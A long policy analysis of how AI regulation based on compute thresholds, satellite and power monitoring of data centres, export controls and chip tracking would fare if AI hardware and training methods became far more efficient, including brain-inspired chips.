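In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of individual models, and identifying those companies by a measure such as spending on AI research. California and New York already do this in part by placing their heaviest duties on developers with high revenue. New York originally based that test on compute instead of revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states still apply the revenue test only to developers who have crossed 10^26 operations, so a high-revenue company whose best model used 9×10^25 operations has no duties under either law.

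In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter for picking out models for closer examination. They don't think a threshold should decide which safety measures a developer must take. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but no one can test a model's abilities until it exists. Compute is also easy to measure, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect guide to risk and that regulators will need to update the threshold.

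Their defence works well for models that a threshold covers unnecessarily. The EU lets the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations argue that it lacks the abilities of the most advanced models, but the developer has to provide the evidence. (Good safety measures don't exempt a model, because the risk they address is still there.) The defence is much weaker for models that the threshold misses, since nobody has to tell the regulator that they exist. More efficient learning increases the number of these models.

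### Powers to change the number or add a model

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a "delegated act", which is faster than passing a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can block it. Article 51 of the AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update but that the Commission hadn't committed to one. Dozens of models were about to exceed the threshold.

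The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission can also estimate training compute from cost, time and energy use. This could avoid the problem of counting operations on a spiking or analog machine, but the energy figure would understate the amount of training done on very efficient hardware.

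A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after a designation, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*. It isn't publicly clear whether the Commission has designated any model on these grounds. To designate a model, the Commission has to know that it exists and have some evidence of what it can do. That is easy enough for a popular chatbot but much harder for a model that a small group trains and keeps private.

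California's officials have less freedom. Only the legislature can change the definition of a frontier model, and no official can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as one. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both considerations favour keeping some measure of compute.

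California lawmakers have considered giving officials more power to change what the law covers. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a new state body set the threshold from 2027, according to a California State Assembly summary. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust who was covered, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. New York's RAISE Act sets its threshold of 10^26 operations in statute, though the office that runs the act can recommend changes in the yearly reports it will publish from 2028. If the operations needed to match a given model fall to a third each year, a developer could match Grok 4 in 2028 with less than half that number.

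## What could power and satellite monitoring still see?

Outsiders can find the largest AI data centres because much of their power and cooling equipment is outdoors. Published estimates of the smallest site they could detect this way range from about 10 to 100 megawatts. If AI hardware became 100 times more energy-efficient, a site that now draws a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would need only 10 megawatts, about as much as a large hospital campus. Analysts would also struggle to estimate the computing capacity of the sites they did find, because they usually work it out from power.

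### How analysts find a data centre

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learns of most data centres from company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, and then looks for them in satellite images. For example, it first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a newspaper. Analysts then searched Madison County on Google Earth, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

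Three kinds of equipment help analysts tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory:

- Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, usually on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows beside the building.
- A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables, but in some countries it is indoors.

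A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Public documents supply some of the details missing from satellite images. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its diesel generators pollute the air. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators sometimes announce large new connections, and companies disclose details in their reports and tax agreements. Analysts often have fewer documents for data centres outside the United States.

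### How they estimate its size

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number of fans. The group then estimates a site's IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment:

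**IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At Google's data centre in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each. From that count, their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one type of cooling unit for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Overall, Epoch AI expects four out of five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

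Computing capacity is harder to estimate because analysts rarely know which chips a site contains. They usually infer the type from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. They then divide the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment, to estimate the number of chips. Finally, they multiply that number by the speed of each chip to estimate computing capacity.

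### Huawei's Horinger site

These methods can still produce a power estimate in a country that publishes less, as they did for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, found three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They excluded the northern zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other zones had dense cooling equipment, enough for about 286 megawatts of IT power.

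The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because a satellite records different colours at different moments. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. A local government notice suggested that builders finished the fourth in September, and Epoch AI expected it to start up in December.

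Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts. This figure includes only the three working buildings and assumes about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the area. Using Huawei's chip sales, Cottier and Bye estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

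By this estimate, Horinger has about 7% as much computing capacity as SpaceX's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI lists at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives 1.5 million, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5%.) But Horinger has 18% as much IT power, because Huawei's chips perform fewer operations per joule. Comparing the two sites by power alone would therefore overstate Horinger's relative computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

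Much more efficient chips would cause a larger error in the other direction. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site that secretly used chips 100 times more efficient would have a million H100-equivalents, almost as many as Colossus 2. An analyst would need to know about the new chips to realise this.

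### How much the search misses

Epoch AI's data-centre project covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute when it launched in November 2025 (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the project covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The estimate for 3 December was 46%. Its 90% confidence interval was wide, from 30% to 79%, because both the capacity of the known sites and the world total are uncertain.

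That leaves about half of the world's AI compute outside the database, even though most of the owners probably aren't hiding it. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the project starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI also says it misses many sites smaller than 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. Only three of the 86 sites were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources.

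Epoch AI is a public research group, so its coverage is closer to a minimum for what a determined government could find. A government could order domestic owners to report their sites, and some governments have spy satellites and informants abroad.

### What monitoring could establish under an agreement

If countries agreed to limit large training runs and declared their large data centres, inspectors would have to check how the declared sites were being used and whether any others existed. Satellite images help mainly with finding undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses satellite images to check what governments say about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. The paper suggests that countries could also promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring,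 as the United States and Russia did in their START nuclear treaties.

Images have already exposed inaccurate statements about data centres. In April 2025 the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this with an image from earlier that month that showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, photographs from an aircraft showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI removed some, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

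Finding an undeclared site is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not distinguish them from other industrial buildings. Infrared images can help, because a data centre in constant use may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes infrared images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. But other computing also gives off heat. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an infrared image of a Bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, where the largest mine uses 700 megawatts.

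Electricity records could reveal large users that don't look unusual from above. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that a government could obtain another country's grid data through espionage or use devices to measure activity on the grid. Detecting smaller violations would require more precise measurements. Grid records don't include electricity a site generates for itself, though in Memphis the turbines were easy to see from the air.

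Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. They identify six approaches, based on features built into chips, devices attached to chips, or information from people, that could each in principle verify compliance without the others. The paper also recommends tracking computing instead of electricity, because electricity has many other uses.

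Once inspectors suspected a particular building, they could take closer measurements of the vibration and noise from its cooling machinery and the electromagnetic signals from its computers. These measurements are especially useful for underground sites, but *How to Catch a GPU* describes them as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a country.

### Where a site stops standing out

Published estimates of the smallest site that monitors could find differ. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the lowest, saying that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centres may occupy part of an existing building and have none of the usual features. Even some of the largest may look too ordinary for an analyst to find without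 knowing roughly where they are.

These estimates differ partly because they concern different tasks. Noticing that a building has a lot of cooling equipment is easier than confirming that it contains AI chips, and checking a suspected location is easier than searching a whole country. The Federation of American Scientists and Epoch AI also base their views on experience with known sites. A better test would be to give analysts images of an area with sites of many sizes and measure how many they find.

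The exact detection limit could matter a great deal. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* estimates that a developer would need about 20,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10^27 operations in two years. They would draw 32 megawatts on average, the same as 26,000 homes. That is well above the paper's own 10-megawatt figure but below the sizes that the Federation of American Scientists considers easiest to identify. With chips ten times more efficient, the same run would need 3.2 megawatts, which is below the 10-megawatt figure too.

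### From a gigawatt to a supermarket

The table shows what would happen to a gigawatt site if its energy use fell by successive factors of ten while its capability stayed the same. The second-to-last column gives the time each reduction would take if chips improve by 40% a year, and the last column gives the time if the number of operations needed also falls by a factor of three each year.

| Reduction | Power | Uses about as much as | Likely to stand out? | Chips alone | Chips and better methods |
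|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 GW | a million American homes | yes | – | – |
| 10-fold | 100 MW | a large chip factory | usually | 7 years | 1.6 years |
| 100-fold | 10 MW | a large hospital campus | estimates disagree | 14 years | 3.2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 1 MW | a large office building | probably not | 21 years | 4.8 years |
| 10,000-fold | 100 kW | a supermarket | no | 27 years | 6.4 years |

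Ordinary silicon may never produce the last two reductions by itself, because both exceed the roughly 200-fold ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated.

The lower rows of the table apply to someone trying to match an older model, or to a government that wants a particular capability. The leading developers keep building larger projects, so their sites would probably stay near the top.

Monitors could still use electricity records to look for a 10-megawatt site. Hospitals, university campuses and some factories also use a lot of power around the clock, but a utility could list its customers of that size and inspectors could visit the ones they couldn't account for. At 100 kilowatts this becomes impractical. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that the United States has millions of comparable businesses, including hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses. If a screening method wrongly flagged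 1% of a million such businesses, inspectors would have 10,000 false alarms to investigate.

### Which signs would remain

More efficient chips would shrink the signs that analysts now rely on most. A data center would give off less heat, so it would need fewer cooling units. It would also need a smaller grid connection and fewer backup generators, so its air-quality permits would contain less information.

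But the owner would still need a lot of chips if energy per operation fell and nothing else changed. Cottier and Bye count Nvidia's B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a million H100-equivalents is 400,000 B200s. At 72 to a rack, they fill about 5,600 racks. If each rack and the space around it took up three square metres, the racks would cover 17,000 square metres, more than two football pitches. The building would still be large, but without cooling equipment it might look like a warehouse.

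A large AI data center would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates that building one costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. If the chips used less energy but cost the same, that equipment would still cost $26 billion. Baker and colleagues suggest auditing companies' finances and asking suppliers for their records. Both could reveal a purchase of this size, even if the chips used little electricity.

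Large construction projects also give monitors time to respond. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers for about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Other sites Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI's satellite sources provide low-resolution images about every three days, which is frequent enough to follow work on that scale, although clouds sometimes block the view.

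More efficient hardware could shorten this warning. Epoch AI found that the main buildings at Abilene cover 0.36 of the site's 3.5 square kilometres. If the site needed less power equipment, it could be smaller and might be quicker to build. A small enough project could move into an existing building with little visible construction.

The number of staff depends more on how hard the work is than on how much power it uses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Any of them might report a violation, and inspectors could interview them. This check would weaken if AI took over more of the research, although people would probably still run the organisation and maintain its equipment.

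Network traffic doesn't have to fall when power use does, either. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that intelligence agencies could look for traffic patterns typical of large training runs. The chips in a run have to exchange results however little energy each calculation uses.

All these signs could shrink if developers needed fewer operations, because they could buy fewer chips, use a smaller building and perhaps employ fewer people. Byrnes describes an extreme case in which ten H100s are enough to train a human-level system. Those chips and their supporting equipment would draw about 17.5 kilowatts. A supermarket uses several times as much, so neither satellite images nor electricity records would be much help.

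### Training spread across several sites

Monitoring individual sites also becomes less effective when a training run is spread across several data centres, because each site draws less power even though the total energy use doesn't fall. A one-gigawatt project divided equally among ten sites would draw 100 megawatts at each, which is still enough to attract attention. If the hardware were also 100 times more efficient, each site would need only 1 megawatt.

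Analysts might find every site and still not realise they belonged to one project. Epoch AI generally treats buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as a single data centre, so it would list more distant ones separately. It often doesn't know which company is using a site or how much of it that company rents.

Baker and colleagues say that progress in decentralised training makes it harder to find violations by inspecting suspicious sites. Whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still reveal them. Using more sites involves more people who might talk, and data has to travel between the sites over outside connections. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* gives an example in which a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 sites if each had only 16 chips. Training across thousands of consumer devices would be even harder to monitor through specialised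 AI chips, but Baker and colleagues expect it would involve many people.

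## Would export controls and chip tracking still hold?

Export controls and chip tracking could still work if chips used much less energy, because they depend on how fast chips are and who has them. They are less effective against brain-inspired chips, because the best-known ones fall below the limits in American export rules and many countries have factories that could make some of them. This weakness matters little for now, since nobody has trained a large model on such chips.

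### How the United States defines a controlled chip

The main American control on AI chips is an entry called 3A090 in the Commerce Department's list of sensitive goods. The full text is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It relies on two measures. Total processing performance is a chip's speed weighted by the length of the numbers it handles:

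**total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number**

The speed is the highest total the manufacturer claims for all the processing units on the chip. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Because the score multiplies speed by the number of bits, a chip that does 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit gets the same score for both.

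Performance density is that score divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. This measure catches small chips that are fast for their size.

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | stricter |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | stricter |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | lighter |
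| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | lighter |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their total processing performance is below 4,800. Another part of the entry covers the fast memory that sits beside AI processors.

Neither measure includes power, so a chip that used a thousandth of the energy at the same speed and size would score the same on both.

The bureau adopted this version of the entry in October 2023, a year after its first AI chip controls, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Because the bureau can change the rules without first asking for public comment, it could adjust its definition much faster than California could amend SB 53 if a new kind of chip became important.

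### The rules in late 2026

Early in 2025 the stricter group needed a licence for export to any country. That May the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion rule, which governed global access to AI chips. The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) quotes a former State Department official who said this decision had let overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. The Commerce Department moved to stop those sales at the end of May 2026.

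Sales to China itself became easier in January 2026. The bureau used to refuse applications by default, but it now considers some case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its DRAM, the separate memory chips that hold most of its data, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 and more memory, qualifies. The B200 doesn't, because its total processing performance is about 36,000. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the US government receives 25% of the payment under the policy President Trump announced.

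The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it restored licence requirements for many countries and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule is meant to keep buyers from getting around the shipping controls by renting chips in a third country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

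### How brain-inspired chips would score

The entry lists "neural processors" and "in-memory processors" among the chips it covers, so brain-inspired chips of these kinds are covered if they reach the thresholds. The table uses the manufacturers' ratings. Intel rates Hala Point, its system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, at 20,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so Loihi 2's speed in the table is that figure divided by 1,152.

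| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 19 | stricter group |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 5,300 | 9 | stricter group |
| IBM NorthPole | about 1,600 | 2 | below the limits |
| Intel Loihi 2 | about 140 | 4.5 | far below the limits |

NorthPole's speed is right at the lowest threshold, but its performance density is too low for either group, mainly because IBM made it on an older process that spreads its 22 billion transistors over about 800 square millimetres. At the H100's transistor density, the same design would take up about 225 square millimetres and have a performance density of about 7, enough for the stricter group. Performance density therefore depends heavily on how advanced the manufacturing process is.

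The January 2026 policy's limit on memory speed also wouldn't cover NorthPole's main strength, because it counts only traffic to DRAM. NorthPole keeps its model in on-chip memory instead of DRAM. It can read that memory at 13,000 gigabytes a second, according to Kashif and colleagues, which is twice the limit.

Spiking chips are harder to score. The formula counts steps in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. A purely spiking chip only adds, so the formula, read literally, might give it a score close to zero. The bureau could instead treat each pulse as a multiplication by one. The score would then be based on the chip's theoretical top speed, even though the chip is idle most of the time. A training threshold, by contrast, counts only the operations a chip actually performs.

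Analog chips raise a different problem, because the entry doesn't make clear whether their analog arrays count towards the score. It applies to chips with at least one "digital processing unit", and most analog designs have digital circuits around their arrays. Suppose an array of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns runs 10 million times a second with 8-bit inputs. It does 10 trillion multiplications and 10 trillion additions a second, for a score of 160. A chip with thirty such arrays would score 4,800 if the bureau counted them, and almost nothing if it counted only the digital parts.

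An older entry, 4A004, covers "neural computers". Many countries share it through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control pact. The entry defines neural computers as devices that mimic neurons and whose hardware can change the strength and number of its connections in response to earlier data. Loihi 2 and BrainChip's Akida may fit this definition because they can learn on the chip. NorthPole can't learn, so it probably doesn't fit. An analog array might fit if it adjusts its own resistors, but probably not if an outside computer sets them.

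The definition has no minimum speed, so it could cover a tiny sensor that learns but exclude a room full of NorthPole chips. The American version allows some licence exceptions, according to *Classification Details*, an unofficial summary. The same entry covers optical computers only if their logic elements are directly coupled optical devices. A chip that multiplies with light but converts every result back into electronic form may not be covered.

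### Would new chips need the same factories?

Sastry and colleagues argue that even far better hardware wouldn't necessarily end compute governance. They expected neuromorphic chips to be useful mainly for running trained models and to depend on the silicon supply chain in the short term. They considered quantum computers distant and poorly suited to training AI, and optical computing mostly speculative. They add that developers would still need computing power, however efficient the hardware became.

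Semiconductor factories made every chip in the next table, which supports the claim about silicon. But compute governance depends on a much narrower supply chain, in which a few companies control the most advanced manufacturing processes. Engineers name these processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology.

| Chip | Type | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | GPU | 4 nm |
| Intel Loihi 2 | spiking | Intel 4, leading-edge when new |
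| IBM NorthPole | on-chip memory | 12 nm |
| IBM HERMES | analog, in memory | 14 nm |
| SpiNNaker 2 (Germany and Britain) | spiking | 22 nm |
| BrainChip Akida | spiking | 28 nm |
| Tianjic (Tsinghua University) | spiking and ordinary networks | 28 nm |
| Peking University's 2026 chip | calculation in memory | 40 nm |
| NeuRRAM (United States and China) | analog, in memory | 130 nm |

Only the H100 and Loihi 2 needed a leading-edge factory. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has made 28-nanometre chips since 2015 and 14-nanometre ones since 2019. Germany, Japan and Singapore also have factories that make chips at or near 28 nanometres.

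Analog arrays gain the least from advanced factories. Their precision depends on how much electric charge they use, and smaller transistors don't change that. Designs with a lot of digital memory on the chip gain more, because each bit takes about six transistors. On an older process, such a design would need even more silicon to hold a model than NorthPole does.

The export rules are also weaker for older processes. A factory that makes a logic chip at 16 or 14 nanometres or below must presume that 3A090 covers the chip, unless the designer or the transistor count shows otherwise. The usual limit is 30 billion transistors, and NorthPole has fewer. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways designers without the bureau's approval can overcome this presumption.

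Performance density counts only the area of silicon with non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the surface. Most chips at 22 nanometres and above have flat transistors, so none of their area counts. The 4,800 threshold therefore seems to be the only one that could apply to them.

The supply-chain argument is therefore strong for any new chip that has to compete with Nvidia's on speed, but weaker for slower chips built from many copies of a simple circuit. NorthPole and the analog arrays also don't need the stacked memory that only a few companies make, so controls on that memory wouldn't stop them.

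### Why low power can mean more chips

A brain has separate hardware for each of its 10^14 or more synapses, and most of it is idle at any moment. A GPU has far fewer multiplying circuits and uses each one over a billion times a second. Copying the brain's approach can save energy, but it takes more silicon to do the same work in the same time.

Ordinary chips face the same trade-off. Suppose an engineer could halve a chip's voltage, and this halved its speed. The energy per operation would fall to a quarter, and the chip's power to an eighth. An owner with 10,000 chips at 700 watts each would need 20,000 at about 88 watts each to do the same work. Total power would fall from 7 megawatts to 1.75, but a registry would have twice as many chips to record.

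The difference is larger for NorthPole. Completing Grok 4's training run in three months would take about 114,000 H100s. Purely as a measure of scale, matching their rated speed would take about 1.1 million NorthPole chips, which would draw 47 megawatts, compared with 80 for the H100s. About 60 of either chip fit on a standard silicon wafer, so the NorthPole chips would need about 19,000 wafers and the H100s 1,900.

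An order for a million chips is hard to hide, and it gives investigators more suppliers, shipments and serial numbers to check. But this helps only if someone is tracking those chips, and a registry based on the 3A090 thresholds wouldn't include any of the million NorthPoles. Production wouldn't be much of a bottleneck either, since a large factory can process tens of thousands of wafers a month.

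Low-power AI could also need fewer chips. An adjustable resistor takes up much less space than six transistors, so a mature analog design might store a model in less silicon than NorthPole does. Even if a registry tracked 99.9% of 10 million chips, 10,000 would be untracked, and Byrnes expects that training a human-level system would take only 10.

### Registries, location checks and built-in reporting

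*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to working. One is a chip registry, which would give each chip an identity and track it from manufacture to destruction. Ansari considers this possible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022. If AI moved to 28-nanometre chips, a registry would have to pick out the AI chips from a much larger supply.

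No international registry of AI chips exists. The US government has partial records because exporters must state the chips' total processing performance when they apply for a licence, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

For a location check, a trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

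**maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2**

A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, too close to be in mainland China. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has secure circuits that could send these responses.

None of this depends on how a chip calculates, so a spiking or analog chip could also have a secret key and a small secure circuit. One design Ansari describes needs fewer than 40,000 transistors for each security block, a negligible share of NorthPole's 22 billion. But the check needs a network connection, which a battery-powered sensor may not have.

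Built-in reporting would be harder to transfer. An H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but they were designed for finding faults, and the chip's owner could interfere with them. Nobody has built a tamper-resistant version. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it.

A spiking chip would need to count pulses instead, and an analog chip might record how often it used each array. Regulators would then face the same conversion problem as with the legal thresholds. Ansari acknowledges that the taxonomy doesn't systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical hardware, and refers readers to Kashif and colleagues for the neuromorphic case. But their paper is mainly about auditing neuromorphic systems, so it doesn't show which of the 20 mechanisms would work on them.

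In the United States, location checks were still a proposal in November 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate was considering adding to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a March 2026 version that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose location signals, but periodic inspections would also meet the requirement. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for inspections unless these were random or came at short notice.

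The industry disagrees about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its representatives told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for confirmation.

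The 2025 bill defined the chips it covered by reference to 3A090 and related entries. If the final law does the same, chips like NorthPole and Loihi 2 won't need location checks, however many a buyer combines.

### Do controls push China towards brain-inspired chips?

Sastry and colleagues warn that restricting China's access to AI chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. Such a supply chain would be extremely difficult to build, but over time it could leave the United States with less control. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model with a similar result, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation and very loose ones are easy to get around. When American lawmakers moved three export-control measures into the defence bill in July 2026, China's government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing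 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

These arguments apply to chips in general, but brain-inspired designs should be especially attractive to China because some of them need neither leading-edge factories nor stacked memory. Peking University's 40-nanometre chip and China's investment in large spiking systems both fit that explanation.

The timing makes it hard to tell how much the controls contributed. Tsinghua University published its work on the Tianjic chip in 2019, three years before the first American restrictions on AI chips. IBM and Intel have also spent years on similar chips without facing such restrictions.

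China's main response so far has been to build more conventional AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend processors. Even SpikingBrain used Chinese GPUs. No large Chinese developer is known to have moved its training to neuromorphic hardware because it couldn't get enough GPUs. Such a move would be a clearer sign of a shift.

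## What could replace or support compute controls if capable AI became cheap to run?

No single measure could replace compute controls. Rules for large developers would still cover the leading companies, and rules triggered by test results could cover any model that regulators knew about, but neither would help regulators find a small group training a model in private. Limits on research could delay cheaper training methods but would be hard to enforce. Defences against misuse would keep working even after dangerous AI became widely available, but they offer less protection against an AI that its own developer can't control.

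| Response | If each operation takes less energy | If training takes fewer operations | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for large developers | still works | covers the leaders, misses small groups | partly in force in some US states |
| Duties triggered by tests | still works | works on models that regulators know about | bills in Congress, one improvised case |
| Controls on new kinds of chip | works if based on speed | weakens, because fewer chips are enough | slower chips still exempt |
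| Secrecy about training methods | no effect | slows the spread of cheaper methods | mostly companies' own choice |
| Research limits by treaty | harder to verify | slows the discovery of cheaper methods | proposal only |
| Defences against misuse | still works | works, with less time to prepare | piecemeal |

### Regulating the developer

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan want to regulate companies that spend heavily on AI research, regardless of how much compute they use to train any one model. More efficient chips would hardly affect such a rule, since electricity made up only about 6% of the cost of training Grok 4. The rule would still cover the leading companies if training methods improved, because these companies tend to spend the savings on more capable models. Research spending also includes failed experiments and researchers' pay, which a count of training operations leaves out.

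The rule would miss developers who match leading models later, at lower cost. Suppose it applied to developers spending more than $100 million a year. Grok 4's training run cost an estimated $490 million, but if the cost of matching it falls 4.5-fold a year, a newcomer could match it for less than $100 million after just over a year. Byrnes's ten-chip training run would cost around $37,000, far below any plausible limit.

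California and New York already single out developers with high revenue, but only if they have also used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American think tank AEI. The report favours transparency rules because detailed rules go out of date quickly.

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These promises apply regardless of which chips a company uses. But the accord behind them is non-binding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control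 Deadlines* (2026), and it doesn't cover developers who haven't joined.

### Acting on what a model can do

A capability trigger imposes duties when a model shows in tests a particular ability, such as breaking into computer networks without help. The same duties would apply whether the model was trained with 10^22 or 10^26 operations.

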